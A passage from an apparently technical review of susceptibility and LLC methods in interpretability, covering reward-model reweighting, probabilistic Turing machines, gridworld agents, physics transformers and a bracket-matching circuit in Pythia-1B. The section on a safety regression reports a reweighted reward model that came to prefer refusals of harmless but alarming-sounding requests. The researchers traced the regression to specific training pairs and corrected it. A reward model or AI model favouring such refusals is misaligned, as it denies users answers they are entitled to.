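With three observables, Hard accuracy rose by 14.2 points (standard error 1.2), and the gap between Easy and Hard shrank from 45 points to 17. The overall score hardly changed because Easy fell by almost as much as Hard rose. On the Normal split, where style gives no clue, accuracy fell slightly. The model therefore relied less on style but did not become better at judging content. The effect varied by subject, with Hard accuracy rising from 29.9 to 65.9 percent on chat but only from 29.1 to 29.4 percent on code.

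With fifteen observables, Hard accuracy on RM-Bench rose by 10.2 points and the overall score by 1.7, but accuracy on RewardBench 2, a separate benchmark, fell by 4.3 points. The drop matters because the gains were measured on the same benchmark that supplied the observables. RewardBench 2 was not fully independent either, since the researchers consulted it when choosing the targets and α.

The closest competing method, SteerRM, suppresses formatting features found with sparse autoencoders and needs no retraining. Its best published gain on Hard was 10.3 points, or 13.2 when its developers used RM-Bench samples to find the features. Those results are for other reward models, so the comparison is rough. Estimating the susceptibilities for Gemma took about 2,000 GPU-hours.

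The intervention was much too strong for the linear approximation. With n = 74,508 and nβ = 300, αβ is about 1, so the formula predicts that the loss rises by about 2 on Easy and falls by about 2 on Hard. A model that guesses has a loss of only 0.69, and the loss cannot go below zero. The researchers used the susceptibilities to choose the direction of the reweighting, but found a useful strength by trial.

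They also checked whether length alone could explain the result. The correlation between a pair's weight and the difference in word count between its responses was −0.23. In a single run, they used weights based only on word count, scaled to match the patterning weights. Hard accuracy rose to 72.0 percent, but Easy fell to 46.3 and RewardBench 2 to 64.6. Patterning clearly did better than this length rule, but the researchers did not tune the rule's strength, so a milder version might balance these scores better.

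### Tracing a safety regression to the training pairs

The three-observable target had one severe side effect. It lowered Easy accuracy from 96.3 to 52.2 percent on harmless requests that sound alarming, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game. The correct choice in these comparisons is a full answer rather than a refusal.

Each weight belongs to a specific training pair, so the researchers could look for the cause. They found 2,112 pairs in which the rejected response was a refusal and the preferred response was more than twice as long. These pairs had an average weight of 0.27, compared with 0.97 for all pairs. More than a quarter of them had negative weights, so on those pairs the new model was learning to prefer the refusal. Length explained only part of the low average, since pairs with a similar difference in length but no refusal as the rejected response had an average weight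 of 0.56.

To test the explanation, the researchers set the weights of the 2,112 pairs back to 1 and retrained with five seeds. The drop on the alarming but harmless requests shrank from 44.1 points to 13.3, while the overall gain on Hard stayed about the same, at 14.6 points. These pairs therefore caused most of the regression. This result is one of the study's most convincing because the researchers named a small set of examples in advance and changed only their weights.

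The fifteen-observable target had separate observables for these requests, so it largely avoided the problem without manual correction. Easy accuracy on them fell by only 1.7 points. The extra detail did not protect performance elsewhere, as the larger loss on RewardBench 2 shows.

### Reusing the weights on other models

The researchers also trained other reward models with the weights they had computed on Gemma 2 9B. With the three-observable weights, Hard accuracy rose by 16.0 points for Gemma 2 2B and 13.6 for Gemma 2 27B. For Llama 3.1 8B, a model from a different family, the gain was only 2.8 points, with a standard error of 1.6.

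Transfer within the Gemma family makes the method more practical, because one compute-intensive measurement can be reused for several models. It also suggests that the weights capture something about the training pairs that matters beyond one network, so the transfer is not evidence about any specific component of Gemma 2 9B. The weak result for Llama shows that the useful weights also depend on the model or how it was trained.

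### Benchmark gains and internal mechanisms

Higher accuracy on Hard does not show which internal change produced it. The new model might lack a mechanism that favours length, or it might have one that another mechanism offsets. It might also have replaced length with a cue that RM-Bench does not vary. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth et al., 2026) reports that reward models also have biases related to sycophancy, overconfidence, the order of answers and the styles of particular language models.

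Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) prove in *Reward Bias Substitution* that a fixed benchmark cannot establish that a bias has been removed, because shifting it to another feature or overcorrecting it can produce the same scores, even if the evaluator knows the true quality of every response. The difference can appear once a chat model trains against the reward model and produces responses unlike those in the benchmark. In one of their experiments, a length penalty shortened a chat model's answers, as intended, but also made the model overconfident and less accurate on open-ended questions. None of the 30 published bias-reduction studies they surveyed reported enough evidence to rule out such a substitution. *Patterning in Practice* evaluates only the reward models and leaves targets based on a chat model's behaviour to future work.

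The choice of observables also limits what the experiment can confirm about weight sampling. A benchmark loss generally has a nonzero slope at the checkpoint, because training did not minimise it. Elliott and Murfet show that, without degeneracy, the susceptibilities of such a loss are classical influence functions to leading order. The component observable used to study attention heads has no slope at a minimum, so its susceptibilities depend on finer features of the loss. Success with benchmark losses therefore lends little support to the readings of individual heads.

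The sampler's settings also bring the leading term close to GradSim, which takes much less compute. With nβ = 300 and γ = 50,000, localization dominates wherever the curvature is well below 167. The study did not retrain with weights derived from gradients alone, which would have measured how much the posterior contributed.

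## Tests on systems whose structure is known

A direct way to test susceptibilities is to measure a system whose structure is known in advance. Deep linear networks can test samplers because their LLCs are known exactly, but they contain no algorithm to recover. Three lines of work from 2026 use richer systems: small computer programs, agents that navigate a grid, and networks that learn from simulated physics. The researchers know the entire algorithm for the programs. They know the best possible behaviour for the agents and the rules that generated the data for the physics, but they don't know what method the network itself uses in either case.

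### Turing machines with uncertain tables

A Turing machine is a mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one at a time. For each combination of symbol and current state, a table gives the symbol to write, the next state and the direction to move. A table entry can't be changed by a small amount, so a machine has no slightly altered versions and no gradient.

*Interpretability for Turing Machines* (Snikkers, Salazar and colleagues, 2026) replaces every entry in a Turing machine's transition table with a probability distribution. An entry that sends the machine to state s₁ might become a 97 percent chance of s₁ and a 3 percent chance of some other state. A simulation carries these probabilities through every step and ends with a probability for each final state. The loss on an input is minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct final state. If the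 original machine answers every input correctly, its loss is exactly zero, so it is at a true minimum, which trained networks rarely reach.

The task is to accept a string if it contains an A or a 0. The strings have one to three characters and use either the letters A and B or the digits 0 and 1, which gives 28 inputs. The machines only read, always move right, and have a start state, two intermediate states s₁ and s₂, an accept state and a reject state. Each machine's table therefore has 15 free entries with five possible values each, so there are about 30.5 billion possible tables. About 19 million of them classify all 28 strings correctly within five steps. Merging tables that differ only in entries that no run uses leaves 38,019 machines. These machines all give the same answers on the 28 strings, so differences in their susceptibilities must come from how they reach those answers.

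Each table entry is a component, and each perturbation makes one string slightly more common, so the response matrix has 28 rows and 15 columns. The observable is the average loss while only one entry varies. For the localization term, the researchers use a Dirichlet distribution, a standard choice for random probabilities, because a Gaussian would not suit values that cannot be negative and must add up to one. They sample with a Langevin method designed for the Dirichlet distribution. At their settings, an entry keeps its original value with an average probability of 0.96 before the loss has any effect.

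### Structure recovered from the programs

Some machines send accepted and rejected strings through different intermediate states. In one example, every accepted string passes through s₁ and every rejected string through s₂. Another example lacks this separation, because the accepted string BBA passes through both states. Snikkers and colleagues prove that the separation affects the response matrix.

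Take an accepted string x and an entry e for a state that only rejected strings visit. Changing e never affects x, so the loss on x stays at zero throughout e's chain. The two-chain estimator then reduces to

χ̂ = ⟨L²⟩_e + ⟨L⟩_e b_x, with b_x = ⟨ℓ_x − L⟩_full.

Only b_x depends on the string, so every column in this block of the matrix is a constant plus a multiple of the same list of numbers. The block therefore has rank at most 2, meaning that all its columns are combinations of the same two columns.

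The researchers checked every way of dividing the states between acceptance and rejection. A machine was separated exactly when some division kept both relevant blocks at rank 2 or below, and this held for all 38,019 machines. The derivation guarantees that separated machines pass this test for any samples, even ones from the wrong distribution. The informative result is that every unseparated machine failed, which the derivation does not guarantee. Sampling noise is unlikely to explain these failures, because in the blocks that exceeded rank 2, the third singular value (zero for a matrix of rank 2) was typically about half the largest.

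The formula also shows that entry e generally has a nonzero susceptibility to x even though it plays no part in processing x. This susceptibility varies from string to string with the baseline b_x, which comes from the chain in which all entries move. A nonzero susceptibility is therefore not enough to show that a component does anything with an input. The estimates for attention heads use the same baseline.

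A second theorem applies to machines whose table stays the same when A is exchanged with 0 and B with 1. In such a machine, the start-state entry for reading A must have the same response to the string BA as the start-state entry for reading 0 has to the string 10. To test this on estimates, the researchers measured the share of a matrix's squared size that breaks the symmetry. The median was 0.015 for machines whose runs respect the exchange and 0.183 for the others. The theorem requires a relaxation that treats all table entries alike. The symmetry also appeared approximately with a relaxation that depends on the order of the entries, so equal treatment does not seem essential to the result.

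The separation between accepted and rejected strings is also the main difference between machines. Across all the matrices, the first principal component correlated at −0.97 with a score for how often runs enter the wrong group of states. A linear classifier distinguished separated from unseparated machines without error when tested on machines left out of its training data.

Other structure was harder to find. The researchers could explain some smaller clusters by particular table entries, such as whether both intermediate states lead to acceptance when the machine reads a blank. But they found these explanations by trial and error, and some clusters appeared only after they raised the inverse temperature from 30 to 1,000. The susceptibilities sort programs by properties the researchers already knew how to define, but do not reconstruct the table.

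The accuracy of the samples is also uncertain. On one machine, Snikkers and colleagues compared their sampler with NUTS, a slower method that explores a distribution along long, adaptive paths. With a flatter Dirichlet distribution, the two methods agreed closely on which strings cause similar responses (at least 0.988 out of 1). At the setting used for the main experiments, the agreement was only 0.49. The researchers consider the comparison uninformative there because the density becomes infinite at the edges, but without it the main setting has no independent check. Under the Dirichlet distribution alone, about five draws in six leave an entry with more than 99 percent of its original probability. The averages therefore depend heavily on a minority of draws with larger errors, which short chains can easily miss or overcount.

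### Regret in place of loss

Reinforcement learning has no dataset of correct answers, since an agent learns from the rewards that follow its actions. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* adapts the theory by replacing the loss with the regret,

G(w) = R_max − R(w),

where R(w) is the expected reward of an agent with weights w, and R_max is the highest expected reward that any weights can achieve. In the main experiments, a simulated mouse on an 11-by-11 grid earns 0.98^(T−1) for reaching a piece of cheese in T steps. If it takes 12 steps where 10 would do, its regret from that starting position is 0.98⁹ − 0.98¹¹, or about 0.033.

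An agent's weights affect which sequences of moves it makes, so rewards recorded under one set of weights do not directly measure how well another set would perform. The theory corrects for this by multiplying each recorded outcome by the ratio of the sequence's probability under the new weights to its probability under the old ones. With this correction, the free energy can be proved to have the same form as before, nG + λ log n to leading order, so the same trade-off between performance and complexity applies to agents. The proof assumes that no possible sequence earns more than the best expected reward from its starting position. This holds in the grid, where moves have fixed results, but fails where chance can give an agent more than the best expected reward.

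The network receives the grid as an image, which three convolutional blocks process before two further layers and a final layer choose a move. In 40 percent of the training episodes, the cheese was in the top left corner, and in the rest it was in a random place. Training typically went through three phases. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities*, measured refined LLCs and susceptibilities in each:

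| Phase | Behaviour | Largest refined LLCs | Starting positions with the largest responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left at random, ignoring the image | Last two layers | Mouse to the right of the cheese, below it, or both |
| 2 | Takes a shortest path to the corner, through the cheese if possible | Convolutional blocks | The same as in phase 1 |
| 3 | Takes a shortest path to the cheese | Convolutional blocks | At first, all the other positions |

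The LLC of the whole network jumped at each transition while the regret fell. The refined LLCs also agree with the known behaviour. Moving up or left at random requires no vision, and the refined LLCs of the convolutional blocks rose only when the agent began to use the image. During phase 3 the LLC of the whole network gradually declined even though the behaviour hardly changed.

### An asymmetry hidden by equal performance

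To measure susceptibilities, Elliott and colleagues made one starting position slightly more common, used the rise in regret as the observable, and varied one of six components at a time. They argue that the results reveal internal development that an agent's behaviour does not show.

The researchers' phase 1 example of a latent understanding of the environment is weak. The agent ignores the image in this phase, yet the susceptibilities already distinguish positions where moving up and left can reach the cheese from most positions where it can't. The rewards alone could produce this separation, because the agent earns no reward from those other positions and small weight changes barely alter that.

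Phase 3 provides better evidence. The agent now does almost equally well from every position, but at first its susceptibilities form two clusters, one for the positions that the phase 2 strategy already handled and one for the rest. Agents trained with the cheese always in a random place also developed an asymmetry, although their task favours no direction. In about 79 percent of 101 runs, one or two of the four straight directions had clearly lower susceptibilities than the diagonal ones. These directions varied between runs and depended mostly on the initial weights.

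To test whether the asymmetry was real, the researchers used activation steering, which involves no weight sampling. They recorded the network's activations with the cheese on one side of the mouse and then on the opposite side. They then added a growing multiple of the difference to the first set until the agent stopped preferring to move toward the cheese. In the last hidden layer, the directions singled out by the susceptibilities needed a multiple 0.076 larger on average, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.054 to 0.098. The researchers could also influence which direction stood out by changing where the mouse started during training. When it started directly to the right of the cheese in an extra 20 percent of episodes, that direction was the only distinguished one in 60 of 100 runs. An extra 30 percent raised this to 77 of 100, compared with about 15 percent under uniform training.

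In another test, the researchers removed starting positions from the training data. Two small groups of positions had stood out as streaks in the phase 1 plots. In both, the cheese was next to the top left corner, and the mouse started along the edge on the other side of the corner. Without these positions, 67 percent of agents reached phase 3, compared with 91 percent normally and 89 percent when the researchers removed the mirror-image positions near the opposite corner. The streak positions clearly help learning. However, someone who knew the task could have picked them out without susceptibilities, because an agent heading for the top left corner ends up one step from the cheese in these positions but not in the mirror-image ones.

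Several findings conflict with the researchers' interpretation:

- When the cheese was in the corner in half of the episodes, agents were harder to steer away from cheese to their left or above them, even in the 63 runs where the susceptibilities did not single out these positions.
- If the asymmetry were a remnant of the phase 2 strategy, agents that skipped phase 2 should show less of it. They were more asymmetric under steering.
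- By the end of uniform training, the susceptibilities singled out a direction in only 2 of 97 runs, but the difference in steering remained. Susceptibilities from early in training predicted it better than those from the end.

The experiments therefore support part of the claim. Susceptibilities detected an internal difference that performance did not show, and an unrelated method confirmed it. But the difference persisted after the clusters merged, so similar susceptibilities do not show that a network handles two inputs the same way. The researchers also tried to design training data that would change the clusters in phase 3, without clear results.

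### Networks that learn from physical data

In these experiments, the perturbation changes a physical quantity that affects all the data at once. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* begins with percolation, a standard model of how connected paths form in random materials. Each site of a 16-by-16 grid is filled with probability h, and the dataset contains only grids in which filled sites connect the bottom row to the top. A transformer with about 15 million weights predicts the sites one by one, starting from the bottom. It receives h as an input and is trained on values of h from 0.35 to 0.6.

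When h changes, the population loss changes at the rate Cov_x(K, ℓ)/(h(1 − h)), where K is the number of filled sites and the covariance is taken over grids. The susceptibility is therefore a covariance of a covariance,

χ(h) = −Cov_w[φ, Cov_x(K, ℓ)] / (h(1 − h)),

with the outer covariance taken over weight samples. The observable φ is the average loss at the same h. The researchers drew separate samples for each of several values of h, which let them follow the response along the whole family of distributions.

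The overall response was negative below h = 0.475, the middle of the training range, and positive above it, and it shrank toward zero during training. So it mainly reflects how well the network had adapted to different values of h, and gives little information about percolation.

The response was more informative when the researchers counted only the losses at critical sites. A site is critical if, given the sites the network has already seen, no connected path can reach the top unless that site is filled. Measured this way, the response was positive at every h and largest at low h. The researchers concluded that sparse grids make the connection rule easier to learn, and tested this by retraining. Networks trained on more low-h grids did learn sooner to complete connected paths, and those trained on more high-h grids learned later.

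The retraining confirms the prediction, but simpler reasoning might have led to it. When few sites are filled, a connected path has fewer alternatives, so more of its sites are probably critical. The inner product of the gradient at each h with the gradient at critical sites, which takes less compute, also ranked the values of h consistently, but it did so less clearly and changed sign twice while the network was learning percolation.

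On an infinite grid, a connected path of unlimited length appears abruptly when h passes about 0.593. This is the best-known feature of percolation, but the researchers saw nothing special near that value. They attribute this to their small grid, where the transition is gradual. They also did not design the experiment to look for the transition, and their range of h ended just above the threshold.

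The other system had 64 identical round particles that fall under gravity in a box and collide like damped springs. A transformer with about 433,000 weights predicted their positions and velocities a short time later. This dataset has no natural parameter like h, so the researchers created one by weighting each state x in proportion to exp(hψ(x)), where ψ is the total force of all collisions. Raising h from zero makes states with strong collisions more common. The same derivation gives

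χ = −Cov_w[φ, Cov_x(ψ, ℓ)].

The observable was the average loss while only the attention heads varied. Early in training, its susceptibility was positive, so more collisions would have raised this loss. The susceptibility turned negative at about the time the network's errors on colliding particles fell sharply. When all the weights varied, the sign did not clearly change.

The timing agrees with a direct measurement, but the result adds little about where in the network the ability to predict collisions lies. Each particle has its own residual stream, and only attention heads can pass information between particles, so the heads had to be involved. Comparing the heads with the MLP layers would have shown whether the change was specific to heads, but the researchers measured only the heads and the network as a whole.

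### Kinds of structure recovered

The clearest successes were in identifying which inputs use the same parts of a system. Susceptibilities distinguished programs that separate two kinds of input from programs that mix them, and revealed directions that an agent handled differently even though it performed equally well in each. They also reflected symmetries in the programs and, together with LLCs, tracked when new abilities appeared. No experiment recovered the order of steps in an algorithm, and most successful readings required someone to choose a suitable property in advance, such as critical sites or collision force.

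The programs are the strictest test and also the least like language models. Some blocks have such a low rank because an entry that a run never reads has no effect at all on its result. In a transformer, nearly every token passes through every head and MLP layer, so this pattern should hold at best approximately. The data here can also be listed in full, unlike the text a language model learns from. The 28 strings are the entire dataset, and the gridworld has only 14,520 possible starting positions, so researchers can compute the regret exactly.

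The physics networks are transformers, but a few equations generate their data, so researchers can use those equations to choose which property to measure. For language models, researchers have to establish the structure through experiments on the network itself, such as the interventions that identified a bracket-matching circuit in Pythia-1B.

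## A comparison with a circuit found by intervention in Pythia-1B

Ji and colleagues used interventions to find a circuit in Pythia-1B, a language model with about one billion weights. They then measured how the loss rises around the weights of every attention head and MLP at every published checkpoint, and compared these measurements with the circuit. They found the circuit without sampling weights, so it can serve as an independent check on the measurements.

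### The bracket task and its circuit

The network reads strings of properly nested brackets, such as ( [ ] ). The main strings have four kinds of bracket, nested at most 16 deep. Each closing bracket must match the most recent bracket that is still open. An ordinary program finds that bracket at the end of a list called a stack. It adds each opening bracket to the end of the list and removes it when that bracket closes. The program records the stack's contents at every position, so researchers can test whether the network tracks them too.

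At positions where a closing bracket comes next, Pythia-1B's top prediction is correct 59.5 percent of the time. This understates how well the network identifies the right closing bracket, because a new opening bracket would also be legal at 89 percent of these positions, and 77 percent of the network's errors are opening brackets. Among the four closing brackets, it ranks the correct one first 86 percent of the time.

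To find the circuit, Ji and colleagues ablated each of the 144 components (128 heads and 16 MLPs) in turn. They also started from an ablated network and restored components one at a time until it recovered 80 percent of its normal preference for the correct closing bracket over a wrong one. With path patching, attention patterns and other standard tools, they then assigned roles to 26 components:

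| Role | Components |
|---|---|
| Encode the current token | The MLP and all eight heads of layer 0 |
| Update the stack | The MLPs of layers 1 to 5 and three heads in layers 1 and 2 |
| Read the required kind of bracket | Five heads in layers 7, 9 and 14 |
| Choose the closing bracket | The MLP of layer 11 |
| Shape the final prediction | The MLPs of layers 13 to 15 |

They tested these roles on new strings. A 24-dimensional subspace of the activations encodes the stack. Removing it from the eight components that update the stack lowered accuracy from 61.4 to 14.8 percent, while removing random subspaces of the same size left accuracy between 58.4 and 62.6 percent. This is strong evidence that the network tracks the stack and uses it.

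The boundary of the circuit is less certain. In another test, the researchers removed from eleven heads and four MLPs a three-dimensional subspace that encodes the answer, and accuracy fell to 39.3 percent. Seven of those heads are not among the circuit's 26 components, so some of the other 118 components also contribute to the task. This makes any comparison between the circuit and the rest of the network less clear. The components' roles also changed during training. On strings with two kinds of bracket, ablating one of the layer-7 heads clearly hurt performance at step 3,000 but slightly helped it by step 32,000.

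### A region where the predictions survive

To study the mechanism that training produced, Ji and colleagues needed weight changes small enough to leave the network's predictions nearly intact. For a change u in one component's weights, they defined the loss as

K(u) = average over inputs x of KL( p(· | x, w*) ‖ p(· | x, w* + u) ).

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another and is zero only when they are equal. The checkpoint is therefore an exact minimum of K, but generally not of the ordinary loss on brackets.

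They expressed each change relative to the typical size of the weights, meaning the root mean square of the weight matrix in question. A change counts as inside the region if it meets all of these conditions:

- The average KL divergence is at most 0.02 nats, the unit of loss when logarithms are natural.
- The ordinary loss changes by at most 0.1 nats and accuracy by at most two percentage points.
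- No weight matrix moves by more than half its typical size.

The limits on predictions apply at closing brackets and over all tokens together. They also apply when the change is half or a quarter as large.

For the main measurements, the researchers drew 128 random Gaussian directions for each component instead of running a chain. They used each direction with both signs and scaled it to several radii, where the radius r is the standard deviation of the noise. They did this most thoroughly for the 26 circuit components and seven others. At r = 0.025, all 256 draws stayed inside the region for nearly every component and checkpoint. This was true in 88.5 percent of cases at r = 0.1 and 52 percent at r = 0.2. To approximate a posterior, they then weighted each draw by exp(−τK), where τ plays the role of nβ.

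### How far SGLD moved the weights

Ji and colleagues also tested whether SGLD would stay inside the region. They took five components and the full network at four checkpoints and ran two chains for each, or 48 chains per setting. They used plain SGLD without preconditioning, and each chain made only 160 updates. With γ = 100, no chain ended inside the region:

| nβ | Step size | Median displacement, relative to typical weight size | Median KL at closing brackets | Chains ending inside |
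|---|---|---|---|---|
| 636 | 0.00001 | 2.96 | 1.56 | 0 of 48 |
| 636 | 0.0001 | 6.88 | 3.20 | 0 of 48 |
| 1,700 | 0.00001 | 2.96 | 2.24 | 0 of 48 |
| 1,700 | 0.0001 | 6.88 | 3.53 | 0 of 48 |

These distances come from the random noise, so they do not depend on nβ. Over 160 updates at the smaller step size, noise moves each weight by about 0.04, while the reported displacement implies a typical weight of only about 0.013. Longer chains would drift further in flat directions, where γ = 100 eventually allows a spread of 0.1, nearly eight times the typical weight.

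However, 160 updates also give the loss little time to limit how far the weights move. At nβ = 636 and the smaller step size, a direction with curvature 1 takes about 270 steps to settle, and flatter directions take longer, so the chains had not reached the local posterior. The experiment shows that short runs at these settings disrupt the network, but not what long, accurate chains would do.

The choice of loss probably contributed to the changed predictions. These chains used the ordinary loss, counted only where a closing bracket came next. A network can lower that loss by making closing brackets more likely everywhere, including where an opening bracket is just as legal. The sampler was partly training the network on brackets, since the average loss along the chain fell below the checkpoint's in at least 21 of the 24 conditions, which made the LLC estimates there negative. At the smaller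 step size, the median estimates were −172 and −544.

Stronger localization keeps the chains inside but reduces the loss's influence on the samples. Ji and colleagues calculate that holding weights to about 5 percent of their typical size requires γ near 700,000. At nβ = 636, localization then outweighs the loss in every direction with curvature below about 1,100, so the samples reflect almost nothing but the Gaussian prior. This is why all 48 chains stayed inside at γ = 1,000,000.

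Raising nβ along with γ could in principle preserve the influence of the loss. The researchers tried inverse temperatures up to 1,000,000 on seven components, using a Metropolis-adjusted sampler. Most of the failures in their convergence checks occurred at 100,000 and above, where the steepest directions forced steps so small that the sampler hardly moved in the others. Better sampling might solve this problem.

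### Whether earlier studies had the same problem

The samplers in earlier work differ in several ways, so the result does not automatically apply to them:

| Study and model | Sampler | nβ | γ | Updates per chain | Long-run spread in a flat direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues, Pythia-1B | Plain SGLD | 636 or 1,700 | 100 | 160 | 0.100 |
| Urdshals and colleagues, Pythia-1B | RMSProp version | 30 | 300 | 100 | 0.058 |
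| *Towards Spectroscopy*, Pythia-1.4B | RMSProp version | 10 | 300 | About 16,000 | 0.058 |
| Wang and colleagues, 3-million-weight transformer | Plain SGLD | 30 | 200 | 200 | 0.071 |

The RMSProp version did better in the benchmark by Hitchcock and Hoogland. The chains in *Towards Spectroscopy* also ran about a hundred times longer. Both differences should help the loss constrain the weights. Earlier studies also sampled on general text, where a trained checkpoint is much closer to a minimum than it is on brackets alone.

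Even so, the sampling in at least one earlier study must have gone outside any comparable region. Urdshals and colleagues report LLC estimates in the hundreds for the Pythia models at nβ = 30. Dividing an estimate of 100 by nβ gives an average rise in loss of 3.3 nats, 33 times the limit that Ji and colleagues set. The sampled networks must have predicted text far worse than the originals. Urdshals and colleagues list these estimates among the unsolved problems of LLC estimation, because they are low for models with millions to billions of weights. This objection weakens their comparison with compressibility less than it would weaken a claim about a mechanism, because compression also damages the network, and they allowed it to raise the loss by 0.5 nats.

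The same calculation can't be done for the susceptibility studies without the average loss at their samples. If typical weights in Pythia-1.4B are similar in size to those in Pythia-1B, a spread of 0.058 is several times their size. But a large movement in a truly flat direction changes no predictions, so distance alone doesn't show how much the predictions changed. *Patterning in Practice* used γ = 50,000, which limits the spread to about 0.0045. Its samples were probably much closer to the original network, but this required a stronger prior.

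### Separating curvature from everything else

The next question is whether the draws inside the region contain information beyond curvature. For a random Gaussian direction z scaled to radius r, the average loss is

average of K(rz) = A r² + B r⁴ + smaller terms.

Odd powers of r cancel because z and −z are equally likely. The first coefficient, A, is half the trace of the Fisher information matrix, so it adds up the curvatures in all directions. The quartic coefficient B describes the first departure from a quadratic loss. For K(u) = ½u² + cu⁴ in one dimension, A is ½ and B is 3c.

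Ji and colleagues isolated B by measuring the average loss at two radii. Subtracting four times the loss at r/2 from the loss at r removes the quadratic part:

A r² + B r⁴ − 4( A r²/4 + B r⁴/16 ) = ¾ B r⁴.

They also evaluated the quadratic approximation on the same draws, so that differences between random samples could not obscure the comparison. The median difference between the average loss and the approximation was 0.04 percent at r = 0.025, 0.65 percent at r = 0.1 and 2.5 percent at r = 0.2.

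Inside the region, then, the Fisher matrix almost completely determines a component's LLC estimate. The quadratic formula for the estimate uses only the matrix's eigenvalues, so the researchers could compute the estimate at any inverse temperature without sampling weights. They approximated the eigenvalues for all 144 components at all 154 checkpoints, 22,176 cases in total.

By that formula, the estimate is proportional to the Fisher trace when τr² is small and approaches half the number of curved directions when τr² is large. For example, a direction with curvature μ such that τr²μ = 100 contributes about 0.495 to the estimate. Doubling its curvature raises this only to 0.4975 but doubles its contribution to the Fisher trace.

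The count kept growing up to τr² = 1,000,000, roughly quadrupling with each of the last two tenfold increases in τr², because there was no gap between steep and flat directions. No setting therefore gives a value identifiable as the true LLC. The quartic correction is tiny by comparison, with a median of 0.032 percent of the estimate at τr² = 10,000.

### Agreement with ablation in the trained network

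At the final checkpoint, Ji and colleagues estimated each component's LLC with a Metropolis sampler at r = 0.1 and τ = 1,000. They also set each component's output to zero and measured the KL divergence from the original predictions. The rank correlation between the two measurements was 0.64. It was 0.51 among the heads and 0.80 among the MLPs, so it does not merely reflect the size difference between MLPs and heads.

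On brackets in natural text, the correlation fell to 0.16, and among the heads it was −0.18. This test had only 177 scored positions, compared with 5,493 in the synthetic strings, so chance may play a larger part. The circuit still seems to matter in natural text, since removing the stack subspace there lowered accuracy from 83.6 to 58.2 percent. The correlation was still only 0.19 when the researchers reduced each output by 1 percent instead of ablating it fully, so the size of the intervention does not by itself explain the mismatch. They attribute it to the LLC estimate combining all directions in a component's weights, while ablation tests a single change to its output.

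The choice of coordinates also had a large effect on the correlation with ablation. The main experiment scaled the noise to the typical size of each weight matrix. In a control, every weight received noise of the same absolute size, and the correlation rose from 0.64 to 0.86 on synthetic strings and from 0.16 to 0.56 on natural text. The control also used a different overall amount of noise, but this probably matters little. In the range where the estimate follows the Fisher trace, more noise multiplies every component's value by nearly the same factor and leaves the ranking unchanged.

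Unlike the true LLC, these finite estimates depend on the coordinates. A correlation of 0.86 is encouraging, but nobody has a principled reason to prefer equal absolute noise to noise scaled to the weights. Choosing equal absolute noise because it agrees with ablation would make the comparison circular.

A smaller experiment linked random weight changes to the known circuit more directly. The researchers took eight sampled settings of a layer-14 head that reads the required bracket, recorded how each setting changed the head's output, and inserted only part of that change into the original network. On synthetic strings, the part in the three-dimensional answer subspace produced 67 percent as much KL divergence as the full change, while the parts in random 94-dimensional subspaces produced about 3 percent. Changes to the head's weights thus affect the network's predictions mainly by altering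 the answer. The pattern was much weaker on natural text and in the layer-11 MLP, and finding it required the answer subspace from the earlier interventions.

### Changes during training

If the shape of the loss shows when a mechanism forms, a component's measurements should change at the same time as its ablation effect. Ji and colleagues compared the changes in both between neighbouring checkpoints, after accounting for changes in the task loss, the size of the weights and the training step. For the Fisher trace, the rank correlation had a median of 0.51 and was positive for 97 percent of components. The result was similar when they retested 33 components on new strings.

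Much of this agreement comes from a trend that affects the whole network. When the researchers replaced each component's own ablation effect with the median effect across all components, the correlation was almost the same, at 0.50. When they used the effect of a randomly chosen other component instead, it was 0.26. For 82 percent of components, the Fisher trace matched the component's own ablation effect better than it typically matched another's, so it does contain some information specific to the component, but its changes mainly reflect the network-wide trend.

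A component's Fisher trace can change even when its own weights do not. The researchers built hybrid networks in which the component, the layers before it and the rest of the network came from different checkpoints. On average, they attributed 21 percent of the change in the trace to the component's own weights, 35 percent to the layers before it and 44 percent to the rest of the network. Late in training, the trace usually rose because the component's inputs had changed, while its own weights would have lowered it. Likewise, a turning point in a head's refined LLC curve from Wang and colleagues need not mean that the head itself has learned something, because their settings also bring the estimate close to a sum of curvatures.

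Two other quantities are more specific to each component:

| Quantity | Correlation with the component's own ablation effect | With the median effect of all components |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher trace | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Gain Fisher | 0.97 | 0.12 |
| High-temperature count (τr² = 1,000,000) | 0.40 | 0.13 |

(The name "high-temperature" refers to large τ. Since τ is an inverse temperature, a physicist would call this the low-temperature limit.)

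The gain Fisher measures how the predictions respond when a component's entire output grows or shrinks slightly. If the output is multiplied by 1 + g, the loss is about ½F g², where F is the gain Fisher. Ablation corresponds to g = −1, so its effect would be exactly F/2 if the loss stayed quadratic that far. The correlation of 0.97 therefore means that the effect of slightly scaling a component's output predicts the effect of removing it well. This is useful, and it spares researchers from choosing a replacement value such as zero or an average. But the comparison is close to one between an intervention and a weaker version of itself, and the gain Fisher requires no sampling from a posterior. Once the researchers took the gain Fisher into account, the correlation between changes in the Fisher trace and changes in the ablation effect dropped to 0.07.

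The high-temperature count did poorly on the circuit components, where it would have been most valuable. Changes in the count had a median correlation of only 0.09 with changes in the ablation effect among the 26 circuit components, compared with 0.47 among the 118 components outside the circuit. The gap also appeared within the heads and within the MLPs, so the mix of component types does not explain it. Ji and colleagues conclude that a circuit component grows more important mainly by having a stronger effect along directions that the loss already constrains. These directions become steeper, which raises the Fisher trace but not the count, because the count already includes them. The measure conceptually closest to the LLC therefore largely fails to detect the growth of a circuit that has already formed.

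### Ablating several components together

The eight heads of layer 0 can partly substitute for one another, so removing them one at a time understates their importance. Ji and colleagues compared joint and single ablations, using the fall in the network's preference for the correct closing bracket. They also estimated the LLC for the eight heads together and for each head separately:

| Training step | Effect of joint ablation | Sum of single ablations | Joint LLC estimate | Sum of single LLC estimates |
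|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 1.38 | −0.08 | 1.07 | 1.09 |
| 32,000 | 2.80 | 0.08 | 1.80 | 1.84 |
| 143,000 | 1.56 | 1.33 | 3.90 | 4.14 |

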